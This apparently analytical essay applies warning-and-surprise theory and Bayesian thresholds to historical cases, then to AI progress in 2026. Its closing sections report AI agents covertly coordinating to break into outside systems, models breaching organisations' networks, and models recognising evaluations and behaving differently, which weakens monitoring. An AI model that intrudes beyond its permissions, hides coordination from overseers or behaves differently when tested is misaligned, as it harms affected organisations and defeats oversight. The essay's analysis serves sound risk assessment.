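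Analysts also treated a lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment. But a fruitless search has to lower the estimate, just as a missing sign of attack does. Suppose an analyst thinks it 80 per cent likely that Iraq has weapons, and that a search would find them 40 per cent of the time if they exist. One fruitless search should lower his estimate to 71 per cent, and three independent ones to about 46 per cent. Skilful concealment makes the drop smaller, but a fruitless search still cannot raise the estimate.

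Better handling of the same evidence on Iraq would have made the false alarm less convincing without making the agencies more likely to miss a real programme, so the case is not simply an example of a government that set its threshold too low.

### People who gain from alarm

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger or more certain than the evidence supports. The WMD Commission found no sign that politicians had pressed analysts to change their judgements, but the president had asked it to explain the agencies' mistakes, not the decision to invade. Meyer thinks politicians selected and distorted the intelligence to justify a policy they already preferred. The agencies may also have inflated the threat. A week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force, the CIA released a public version of the October estimate. Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared it with the classified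 text, found striking differences, and accused the intelligence community of misrepresentation.

Some people who exaggerate a threat are sincere. Neustadt and Fineberg reject the popular suspicion that Ford promoted the swine flu programme to win votes, but they think several advisers had other reasons to favour it. One, the dean of a school of public health, told them he had seen a chance to "strike a blow for epidemiology". Officials also feared being blamed for doing nothing. One imagined people saying after a pandemic, "they made the vaccine, they put it in the refrigerator".

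Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, argues that national security policy is weighted towards detecting threats early, and that politicians gain by sounding tough. A government that rightly ignores an exaggerated threat achieves only a "quiet success", which historians rarely write about. He also questions the American response to the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy thought the chance of war was between one in three and even, yet the United States later lived with a Soviet arsenal more than ten times as large. Stigler's argument depends on hindsight, because nobody in 1962 could know that deterrence would hold for decades. But he is right that a correct warning can still lead to a response more dangerous than the threat.

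Other people benefit when no one raises an alarm. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, credit-rating agencies rated many risky products as safe while earning fees from the firms whose products they rated. A person's interest in an alarm is a good reason to look for independent evidence, but it does not show that the alarm is false.

### The case for acting anyway

Copple thinks it is a mistake to wait for unambiguous warning. She describes a planning session at which American officers argued for more than 90 minutes about what "unambiguous warning" meant without agreeing. She wants commanders to write plans that start from ambiguous warning, based on an adversary's posture and readiness for war. She writes that for every success like the American warning about Ukraine, there have been "dozens" of failures like Pearl Harbor. She offers no count to support this. Both of her main cases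 are attacks that happened, so they cannot show how often her approach would produce false alarms.

The Iraq case supports only part of her argument. She associates unambiguous warning with judgements that analysts hold with high confidence. Analysts had "high confidence" that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, according to a defence of the 2002 estimate that ProCon reproduces. A president who waited for unambiguous warning, in her sense, would have received it, and it would have been false. This confirms her view that such warning is not certainty, but the lower standard of evidence she recommends would not have prevented the invasion either.

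Sencer and Millar defend the swine flu programme more directly. They write that when lives are at stake, it is "better to err on the side of ...". They point out that the programme cost $137 million, very little compared with a pandemic. That is a good argument about money, but overreaction can also kill people. The invasion of Iraq, for example, began a long war, and Stigler considers it the main cause of the rise of the Islamic State group.

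Over-reaction may also make people less willing to believe the next warning. The evidence from 1976 is mixed. People in Washington remembered the programme as a fiasco, but Neustadt and Fineberg thought it had little effect on the general public.

### Which responses can be cheap

A prearranged response of the kind Wohlstetter wanted should be cheap and reversible, and preferably useful even if the alarm is false. The table applies these tests to measures from this section's cases and to one from the 2010 volcanic eruption in Iceland.

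| Measure | Cost if the alarm is false | Reversible? | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer surveillance for a virus | Modest | Yes | Can detect other diseases |
| A law to compensate people harmed by vaccines | Low | Yes | Covers later vaccines |
| Making and storing vaccine | The purchase price | Partly | Some, if the strain returns |
| Weapons inspections | Moderate | Yes | Better evidence for the next decision |
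| Closing airspace because of volcanic ash | High, and rising each day | Yes, within days | None |
| Vaccinating healthy people | Money and rare, serious injuries | No | Little |
| Invasion | Many deaths | No | Uncertain, and may create new threats |

The compensation law was an easy precaution that officials neglected. The CDC proposed it in January 1976, before anyone knew of the outbreak at Fort Dix. According to Sencer and Millar, the proposal came back from the Surgeon General's office with the handwritten note "This is not a problem." That summer, manufacturers refused to release the swine flu vaccine without protection from lawsuits. Congress provided that protection only in August, after an unrelated outbreak of Legionnaires' disease had frightened the country.

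Neustadt and Fineberg think officials should have decided separately whether to make the vaccine and whether to inject it. Only making it was urgent, because manufacturers needed to order eggs to grow the virus in. The government could have stored the vaccine and set an automatic trigger for using it, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Some AI companies now set thresholds in advance on a similar principle. At the March meeting, Russell Alexander, one of the CDC's advisers, asked when officials would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

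The CDC had serious objections to storing the vaccine. The vaccine took two weeks to give protection, and in that time influenza could spread through a city and reach other cities by air. Some state officials later said they could have planned and completed vaccination within two months of a new outbreak, which might have been too slow.

Even so, a store of vaccine would have made early injection harder to justify. In the invented example, early vaccination saved 5,000 people if a pandemic came. If stored vaccine would have saved 4,000 of them, injecting it early saves only 1,000 more, and the probability of a pandemic needed to justify early injection rises from 0.4 per cent to about 2 per cent. Two per cent was the bottom of the advisers' range in March, and by October many of them would probably have given a lower figure. If stored vaccine would have saved only 1,000, the threshold is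 about 0.5 per cent, and the CDC's case is much stronger.

A response agreed in advance can also be badly designed. When the volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted in April 2010, European aviation authorities followed long-standing guidance to avoid ash at any concentration. Flights fell by more than 80 per cent within three days, and the closure cost the industry more than $1.7 billion. Five days after the eruption, the authorities began to reopen the airspace according to how much ash it contained. They could correct the mistake quickly because a closure is reversible. Officials who set a trigger in advance should therefore decide what evidence would make them end the response.

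Some responses will always be disruptive and hard to reverse. Preparing for an invasion is the clearest case. Israel could not have called up most of its army in 1973 without disrupting the country and alarming its neighbours. A government can prepare smaller steps to take first, but it has to demand better evidence before taking the large one and accept that it will sometimes be too late.

### What would settle how receptive leaders should be

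Researchers could learn how receptive leaders should be to warnings by counting every warning a government received over, say, twenty years, and recording which ones leaders acted on and which ones were followed by the predicted event. They would also have to count the disasters that came without any warning.

The warnings that leaders rejected would be the easiest to score, because leaders made no response that could have prevented the event. Suppose they rejected 100 warnings, and that responding to each was worthwhile if the event had at least a 10 per cent chance of happening. If 30 of the events happened, leaders were too reluctant to respond. If only 2 did, they were right to reject most of the warnings, though a few may still have deserved a response.

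It is harder to tell whether a warning was false when leaders acted on it, because their response may have deterred the attack. Natural threats often do not pose this problem. The swine flu virus had stopped spreading months before anyone received the vaccine, so vaccination cannot explain why no pandemic followed.

Even a complete count of over-reactions and under-reactions would not show how receptive leaders should be to warnings unless researchers also measured the harm from each. If over-reactions were ten times as common as under-reactions but each did a hundredth of the harm, leaders should probably become more receptive. One war like the invasion of Iraq could reverse that conclusion, so researchers would have to include harm that officials did not foresee when they chose to act.

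## Threats that build up gradually, without a single attack

Researchers can score a warning only if they can tell whether the predicted event happened. This is clear for an invasion, but some dangers grow for years without arriving on any particular day. Even Pearl Harbor was partly gradual. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, excerpted by SKMurphy, Schelling wrote that the results were sudden but the failure behind them was cumulative.

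Wohlstetter later used "slow Pearl Harbors" for disasters whose results are also cumulative. She developed the idea in a 1979 essay, *The Pleasures of Self-Deception*, and in a manuscript she never published. James Johnson and Robert Zarate quote her account in *A Slow Pearl Harbor* (Washington Examiner, 2005). Each change "seems innocent enough" when it happens, but together they may amount to a disaster.

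Hindsight makes the signals before an attack look clearer than they were. But in a slow Pearl Harbor, Wohlstetter thought, "even hindsight is not very clear", and people may argue endlessly about the disaster itself. One reason is that no single step decides the outcome. After the 1973 war, Israelis could ask what would have happened if Zeira had switched on the listening devices. But if a danger grows through fifteen steps, and stopping any one of them would have left it almost as large, nobody can name the step that officials should have stopped.

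### Britain's tolerance of German rearmament

Wohlstetter's example was Britain in the 1930s. Hitler presented arms control agreements as a way to avoid "an unlimited arms race". In her view, Germany used them to slow British rearmament while speeding up its own through violations ambiguous enough for the British to overlook.

British officials had begun overlooking German violations before Hitler came to power. Wohlstetter and her husband Albert, a nuclear strategist, described this in a 1985 essay reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009). The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to disarm after the First World War, and Allied inspectors had wide powers to check. They found secretly armed paramilitary units, a forbidden General Staff working under another name, and hidden contracts for submarines. In 1927 they concluded that Germany "had never disarmed", but the governments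 that received their report ignored or suppressed it.

The inspectors had found the violations and reported them, so noise was not the problem. Many British officials feared communism more than Germany, thought the peace terms too harsh, or regarded France as the greater danger. They also hoped for a new disarmament treaty that would save money. Major General Temperley, a former inspector, was Britain's chief military expert at the Geneva Disarmament Conference of 1932. He had a dossier of German violations and used his influence to keep it secret while an agreement still seemed possible. The British plan would have roughly halved the French army and doubled the German one.

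In many of Wohlstetter's examples, governments want to save an agreement or obtain the next one. Any single violation then seems too small to be worth endangering a major treaty over. She therefore wanted governments to take small changes seriously and make "proportionate counter-moves", which would offset the opponent's gain or persuade him to withdraw. A government could, for instance, publish a violation or suspend one concession without abandoning the treaty.

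The British case supports her advice less firmly than it seems. The Wohlstetters told the story to criticise American tolerance of Soviet violations, and they chose a case in which tolerance ended in a world war. Some treaties keep working even though governments overlook minor breaches. Small counter-moves might also have achieved more against the weak German governments of the 1920s than against Hitler.

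### India's drift towards the bomb

India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied, and the United States had provided its heavy water. Both countries had given their help for peaceful purposes. India called its device a peaceful explosive and denied that it had broken any agreement.

Wohlstetter's *The Buddha Smiles* (1978), which Zarate and Sokolski also reprint, traces India's path to its nuclear test. India decided in 1956 to produce and separate plutonium, long before it decided to make an explosive. After the 1962 border conflict with China and China's first nuclear test in October 1964, Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri apparently allowed preliminary work on a device. Homi Bhabha, who directed India's atomic programme until his death in early 1966, said that India could make a bomb in 18 months. By that spring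 some Indians were saying six months. In August 1972 American intelligence agencies estimated that India could produce a device between a few days and a year after deciding to.

Wohlstetter distinguished between governments committed to getting a nuclear bomb and those that drift towards one. A drifting government may sincerely reject nuclear weapons while its civilian programme shortens the time it would need to build them. A fairly minor event can then lead it to decide to build them. A spy in New Delhi in 1956 might have found no plan for a bomb because none existed yet.

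#### Civilian noise and small approvals

Wohlstetter returned to the case in *Signals, Noise and Article IV* (1979), written with Albert Wohlstetter and Gregory Jones. India said it wanted plutonium for breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use. Canada and the United States had similar long-range plans, so India's plan looked normal. But India's breeder reactors were decades away, and as a poor country it had little economic reason to tie up scarce capital in plutonium it could not yet use.

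The three writers thought this tolerance of uneconomic projects had added to the noise. If governments had supported only nuclear projects that made commercial sense, a plutonium plant with no customers would have stood out. In 1941 the Japanese convoys that distracted the Americans were separate from the carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor, but in India the same plutonium was both a sign of a future bomb and part of the civilian activity that obscured it.

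Still, Japan, West Germany and Sweden also had civilian programmes that involved stocks of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and none of them built a bomb. Such a programme is therefore good evidence that a country could build a bomb quickly, but weak evidence that it will. Wohlstetter accepted that these three governments had excellent intentions, but she worried that intentions could change once the material was in place.

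Foreign help to India arrived in small pieces, such as a shipment of heavy water or training for a few engineers, so nobody had to decide whether India should be able to build a bomb. Officials at middle or lower levels could approve these requests, and they rarely considered high policy. When a request did reach someone senior, its small size was reassuring, and granting it looked like an easy way to please a friendly country. Canada and the United States told India that they regarded any nuclear explosive as military, but neither made India agree to this before the test.

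#### Nothing to report

Inspectors look for violations, so they have nothing to report if every step towards a weapon is legal. Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, which many governments took to cover almost anything short of a bomb. On that reading, a country under inspection could legally come within days of having a weapon.

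The Wohlstetters and Jones replied that the treaty's first two articles limit the fourth. Those two articles forbid nuclear powers to help other countries get weapons, and forbid the other countries to make or acquire them. The argument seems right for a treaty meant to stop the spread of weapons, but it could not have settled the Indian case, because India had refused to sign. India's separate agreements with Canada and the United States were ambiguous, which continued to protect it after the test. Canada stopped almost all nuclear cooperation, but the US State Department argued in 1976 that if the United States stopped delivering reactor fuel, it would be the one breaking an agreement.

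#### Intelligence or response?

Wohlstetter considered the surprise of India's 1974 nuclear test less a failure of intelligence than a failure to decide on a response. Declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) show that intelligence failed too. In 1972 the agencies put the odds that India had decided to test at "roughly even", but according to a later review, their evidence justified odds of 60–40. In January 1974 the American embassy thought an early test was less likely than in previous years.

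The archive summary of the Intelligence Community Staff's *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (1974) describes low priority, poor communication, and too much attention to what India could do instead of what it intended. Reporting declined during the 20 months before the test. Agencies had requested satellite photographs, but nobody asked the photographic analysts to study them. Richelson's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* reports that official reviewers reached very similar findings after India surprised the United States with more tests in 1998.

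Even a better forecast in 1972 would probably have achieved little. Officials finished a study of possible responses that September and sent it to Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, but it languished on his desk. These officials feared that visible American pressure would hasten a test. India already had the plutonium by then, so Wohlstetter was right that the better opportunities had come earlier, when suppliers could still attach conditions to the reactor and the heavy water.

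### Timely warning

A warning is timely if a step towards a nuclear weapon is detected early enough for other governments to act before the weapon is complete. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, has no police force, so timely warning is the most its inspectors can provide.

The time available for a response begins when somebody can reliably distinguish a military purpose from a civilian one, not at the first suspicious sign. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country holding only used reactor fuel needs ten months to make a bomb. Its purpose becomes clear after three months, and other governments need five more to agree on pressure and apply it, which leaves two months to spare. If the country already holds separated plutonium and needs only ten days, inspectors and governments working just as quickly will be months too late.

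Ten days is plausible. The Wohlstetters and Jones point out that Americans assembled the first nuclear bomb in 26 hours in 1945, including time to sleep. In 1947 the United States kept its plutonium bombs in pieces, yet it plainly had nuclear weapons. Under the plans of the 1970s, Japan and West Germany would each have had enough quickly usable plutonium for more than 1,000 bombs in the 1990s.

More frequent inspections could not restore the lost time, so the three writers wanted to keep such stocks out of countries without nuclear weapons. Wohlstetter proposed that the United States supply India with uranium fuel that could not go straight into a bomb, then take back the used fuel. Her plan did not depend on proving that India wanted a weapon, but it would make India rely on foreign suppliers, which India strongly opposed. In the 1950s, Bhabha had opposed a plan for international control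 over plutonium because he thought it threatened the independence of countries that accepted help.

Some officials and nuclear companies argued that a determined country would build its own reactor anyway, so it was better to supply one under inspection. Wohlstetter answered that very few governments were that determined. Most were undecided, he argued, and restrictions could keep them from drifting close enough to a bomb to be tempted.

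### Small signs that add up too late

Suppose a government puts the chance of a disaster at 1 per cent and then sees a series of weak, independent signs, each of which multiplies the odds by 1.3. The first sign raises the probability to about 1.3 per cent, which would justify little action. If officials judge each sign alone, starting again from 1 per cent, they will get 1.3 per cent every time. But ten signs together multiply the odds by almost 14 and bring the probability to about 12 per cent. Fifteen signs multiply the odds by about 51 and bring the probability to about 34 per cent.

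Even careful officials can judge each new step without taking the earlier ones into account. The person who approves this year's shipment may not know about last year's training course, or may now see it as normal.

Adding up the signs correctly may not be enough, because the share of the loss that a response can avert may be shrinking. Suppose this share, e, starts at 0.5 and halves with every five signs. As in earlier examples, the response costs 1 and the possible loss is 20, so the threshold C/(eL) starts at 10 per cent. The last column of the table gives the threshold for a small counter-move that costs a tenth as much as the full response and averts half as much of the loss.

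| Signs so far | Probability of disaster | Share of loss a full response can avert | Threshold for full response | Threshold for small counter-move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 25% | 20% | 4% |
| 10 | 12% | 12.5% | 40% | 8% |
| 15 | 34% | 6.25% | 80% | 16% |

The probability of disaster never reaches the threshold for the full response. After twenty signs the disaster is more likely than not, at 66 per cent, but by then the full response would cost more than it could save even if the disaster were certain. A leader who calculates correctly therefore never makes the full response, because the danger is at first too unlikely and later there is too little left to save. George and Holl noticed a similar problem in preventive diplomacy, where better evidence often arrives after mediation has become harder.

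The small counter-move becomes worthwhile somewhere between the fifth and tenth signs. It could do even more good by keeping e from falling. If e stays at 0.5, the threshold for the full response stays at 10 per cent, and the tenth sign is enough to justify that response. Taking back India's used fuel might have had this effect, because India would still have needed a long time to build a bomb.

These results depend on how fast the chance to respond shrinks. If e halved every ten signs instead of every five, the evidence would pass the threshold by the fifteenth sign, and waiting would be less dangerous.

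They also depend on the signs being independent, which is harder to defend when a danger builds up gradually. India's reactor, plutonium plant and trained engineers all belonged to one power programme. Once India had chosen that programme, most of the later steps would have followed whether or not it wanted a bomb. If only five of the ten signs contain new information and the rest follow from them, the probability is 3.6 per cent, not 12. Analysts must also count reassuring signs, because recording only the alarming ones can make almost any situation look like a slowly building threat. A sign that divides the odds by 1.3 cancels one that multiplies them by 1.3.

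### Surprise from technology

American officials expected the Soviet Union to build an atomic bomb, so only the timing was a surprise. In July 1948 the CIA's director told President Truman that mid-1950 was the earliest date even "remotely possible" and mid-1953 the most probable, according to the Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. The same dates last appeared in a report of 24 August 1949, according to a CIA article. The Soviet Union tested its bomb five days later, nearly four years before the most probable date.

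Soviet secrecy was one cause of the error. The National Security Archive adds that the CIA's analysts were so preoccupied with Soviet intentions that nuclear work became a marginal part of their effort. Reviewers of the Indian surprise complained instead that analysts had concentrated on capabilities and neglected intentions. An agency that overcorrected for either mistake might therefore have made the other. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the Soviet Union also surprised the United States by how soon it tested a thermonuclear weapon, in August 1953, only nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb test.

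The CIA attached caveats to its estimates, and its drafters called one ten-year projection of Soviet production "at best educated guesswork". Readers can easily forget such caveats and remember only a single date. A government that plans to be ready by the most probable date will often be late, even when the estimate is sound.

Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, say that the Soviet bomb came at least five years earlier than intelligence estimates had anticipated. The July 1948 memorandum they cite does not support that figure. The case still fits their framework, written for the Hoover Institution, in which a technology can cause strategic surprise at several points in its life:

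- A discovery can overturn accepted science.
- An expected invention can arrive early, as the Soviet bomb did.
- People can find a new use for an existing product. Consumer drones, for example, became weapons in Ukraine.
- A product can spread faster than rules and habits adapt. Facebook began as a network for college students and within about a decade was a global source of news.
- Harm can appear long after adoption, as it did with asbestos.
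- Several technologies can combine. The internet reached ordinary people only after personal computers and smartphones did.

Langan Riekhof and Lin call a technological surprise strategic if it unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a whole field such as defence or the economy, and requires a major response. Such a surprise can occur without an enemy or anyone who intends the result. They think new uses and long-term effects may now be harder to anticipate than inventions, because papers, patents and commercial activity provide early signs of much new technology. Officials can still miss these signs, as many in Washington did before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 AI model in 2025.

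The framework is useful because it directs attention beyond the date of an invention, but it may be too broad. One of its examples is the printing press, which took about 50 years to spread across Europe, and it is hard to say which government was surprised or when. Langan Riekhof and Lin also accept that policymakers have some discretion over whether a surprise counts as strategic, since this depends partly on their reaction. That is a particular problem for slow dangers, because officials who never react to one can conclude that it was not strategic, although their failure to react may be what needs explaining.

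### Whether the theory needs an attacker

Intelligence services often define a threat as a capability combined with an intention to use it. Proctor points out that this definition does not fit pandemics or complex systems, which can produce results that many people in them do not want. He instead defines a threat as a possible future event that would impose unwanted costs on someone. He also notes that the end point may be a matter of judgement, as when a government loses control or a financial system collapses.

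Historians of Pearl Harbor can tell which reports were signals because they know the target and date Japan chose. People who warn of a gradual danger have to specify the event themselves, preferably in advance. For example, others can check the claim that India could make a bomb within three months of deciding to, but not the claim that India is becoming dangerous.

Some difficulties disappear when there is no attacker. A virus does not deliberately hide its spread. Handel's paradox, in which disbelief encourages the enemy to attack, does not apply either, because governments' belief that asbestos was safe did not make it more harmful. But there is also nobody to deter. Wohlstetter's counter-moves were meant for an opponent who might withdraw. With a product like asbestos, a government has to restrain many companies and customers, each of whom may have a legitimate reason to produce or use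 a little more of it.

Some of the rival explanations apply to gradual threats better than others. Betts's account of leaders who wait too long and the arithmetic of thresholds both apply even without an attacker. Bar-Joseph and McDermott's emphasis on particular officials is harder to apply to India, where many people in three countries made small decisions over 18 years. Dahl's theory is the most discouraging. If leaders act mainly on precise tactical warning, they will rarely act on a gradual danger, because it may have no date or plot for an informant to reveal.

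The historical evidence for extending the theory this far is limited. German rearmament, the Indian test and the Soviet bomb all built up over years, but each involved a government that made decisions and kept secrets, and the two nuclear tests had exact dates. These cases show how warning can fail during a slow build-up, but they are weaker evidence about dangers that nobody intends.

Governments can prepare for some dangers that have neither a date nor a known attacker. Langan Riekhof and Lin give the example of a quantum computer that could break current encryption. Many experts expect one to be built eventually, and agencies could work out now which of their secrets it would expose. An adversary may already have copied encrypted messages to decrypt later, so an agency that waits until the computer is built will be too late to protect them.

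## How clear the signals of AI capability are

The growth of AI capability also has no fixed date or single attacker, but public tests show its direction clearly. Outsiders know much less about how fast the leading companies' unreleased systems are improving, and they learn of some serious incidents months late. Missing information therefore explains the uncertainty in late 2026 better than noise does, although there is plenty of noise.

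### Gains that outsiders can measure

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests AI models on software tasks of different lengths. Its researchers time skilled people on each task, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 they reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it grows nearly elevenfold in two years. A minister can interpret a task length more easily than a percentage on an unfamiliar exam.

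By June 2026, evaluators were running out of tasks hard enough to find the limits of AI models. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. But the model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

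Governments also have their own evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 leading systems. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes "an extraordinary pace of development" to policymakers. Reading that report alone would have given an official strategic warning.

### Incidents that came to light late

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Roughly 700 agents took part, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated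 and Behaved* (2026), although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

People in AI debates call such an event a warning shot, meaning a limited incident that shows a larger danger before it arrives. This one showed that agents can cooperate against an outside company, so that claim no longer has to rest on theory. It also showed that monitoring was weak, since the agents were able to keep going for days.

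Anthropic took much longer to find one of its own incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. The search missed some transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth case, from January, while collecting files for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

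The evidence of the January break-in had therefore been in Anthropic's files for about seven months, a signal buried in an enormous archive that nobody had searched properly. Outsiders, including any government trying to judge the risk, did not have the information.

The Australian government had a similar experience. Information Age reported in November 2026 that in June an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and that the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor, but for about three months officials were making policy on AI without knowing about the breach.

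Late discovery can also hide a trend. If the rate of incidents doubles every four months and each incident takes four months to discover, an official who counts the known incidents will always see half the true rate.

### Scores, surveys and sellers

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. It saturates when the best models get nearly everything right. After that, a slightly better model and a far better one get about the same score, so the score hardly helps to tell them apart. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio between the two possibilities is close to 1.

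When tests saturate, companies turn to other indicators, which are also flawed. A forum thread by wunan discusses an Anthropic system card, the document a company publishes about a new model, in which all the tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. The company had also asked heavy users how much the model sped up their work. Their median estimate was a twofold speedup, which some writers in the thread did not believe. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools but thought the tools had made them faster. Those tools are now out of date, but the experiment is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

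METR (2026) later criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the sample size, the coarse questions and the way the company framed them. Code output is not a much better measure of the speed-up from AI, partly because a company can write and test many more ideas without finding good ones more often. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to infer the speed-up from Anthropic's code output, and acknowledges that colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

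The people giving the warnings may also profit from them. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI might outrun human control. A sceptical listener could take the warning as advertising, since a dangerously powerful product sounds valuable. Yet METR found that Anthropic's public report in August had understated how fast its research was accelerating. Rapid progress may please investors but not regulators, so a company's interests can lead it to overstate or understate its speed, and discounting every claim by the same amount would not correct for this.

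Independent forecasters also disagreed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3. An estimate published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September was at least 1.5. Both figures were for the current year, and people inside the companies had data that could have narrowed the range.

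### What the data inside Anthropic showed

METR staff spent about eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR's main published measurement, an index that combines many benchmarks, gave 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

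METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers move faster, which is a serious concern if speed is the danger. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Publishing it would have let outsiders argue about the same evidence, though it would not have ended the argument.

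Public statements in the preceding months were calmer. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described the model's effect on the pace of research as in line with current trends.

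METR's earlier assessment from outside the company was also limited, as it relied mainly on the connection that customers use. On 23 September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers and thought the model unlikely to fully automate AI research. It refers readers to the later assessment from inside the company for a broader understanding.

Mowshowitz also points out that the scores of public models alone are consistent with one jump in capability followed by a return to the old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the scores of unreleased internal models are added to the graph. This fits Kahn and Levite's account, because an analyst with excellent judgement but no access to the internal scores could reasonably have reached the wrong conclusion.

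#### Why a doubling may conceal a larger change

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment. She reasons that progress in AI comes from more computing power and better methods. METR ruled out growth in computing power as the cause of the acceleration, so better methods must account for all of it.

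Suppose each source used to contribute half of a total of 1. If the total rises to 2 and computing power still contributes 0.5, better methods must contribute 1.5, three times as much as before. Finding those methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple model that Cotra uses, the two matter about equally:

rate of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

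If the computing power for experiments follows its past trend, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour. Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9 times under different starting assumptions. She raises her guess to about 10 because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Cotra notes that Anthropic employees informally report a twelvefold gain. That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because METR itself has doubts about staff surveys. Nobody has shown that the formula describes AI research well, either. But her general point does not depend on the exact numbers. If computing power did not cause the acceleration, researchers' work must have changed more than the headline figure suggests.

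### Models that suspect a test

The classic theory of surprise treats misleading evidence, such as the false radio traffic that Japanese stations broadcast in 1941, mainly as the work of an enemy. An AI evaluator can be misled without anyone planning it, because a model may learn to recognise tests and behave differently in them. Its developers may not know how large the difference is.

AISI published its latest findings on 2 December 2026. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. AISI warns more generally in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*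 that some are weakening faster than the institute's researchers expected.

A model can consider that it may be in a test and then act as it would have anyway, so the 96 per cent figure is not the share of runs in which the model changed its behaviour. Anthropic has another measure that comes closer to capturing the effect on behaviour, which cheema (2026) examines in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator uses tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge then scores whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached the company's cut-off in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for better or worse.

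A good test result could become almost worthless if models notice when they are being tested. Suppose, with invented figures, that evaluators think a new model has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe. A safe model passes their test 99 per cent of the time, and an unsafe one that does not notice the test passes 20 per cent of the time. A pass then lowers the chance that the model is unsafe to about 5 per cent. If an unsafe model usually notices the test and so passes 90 per cent of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to about 19 per cent. A failure is still informative, since it raises the chance to about 71 per cent.

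XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, but disagree about why newer models behave better. One explanation is better training, and the other is that newer models are better at recognising tests. More tests of the same kind cannot show which is right, since newer models would do well under either explanation.

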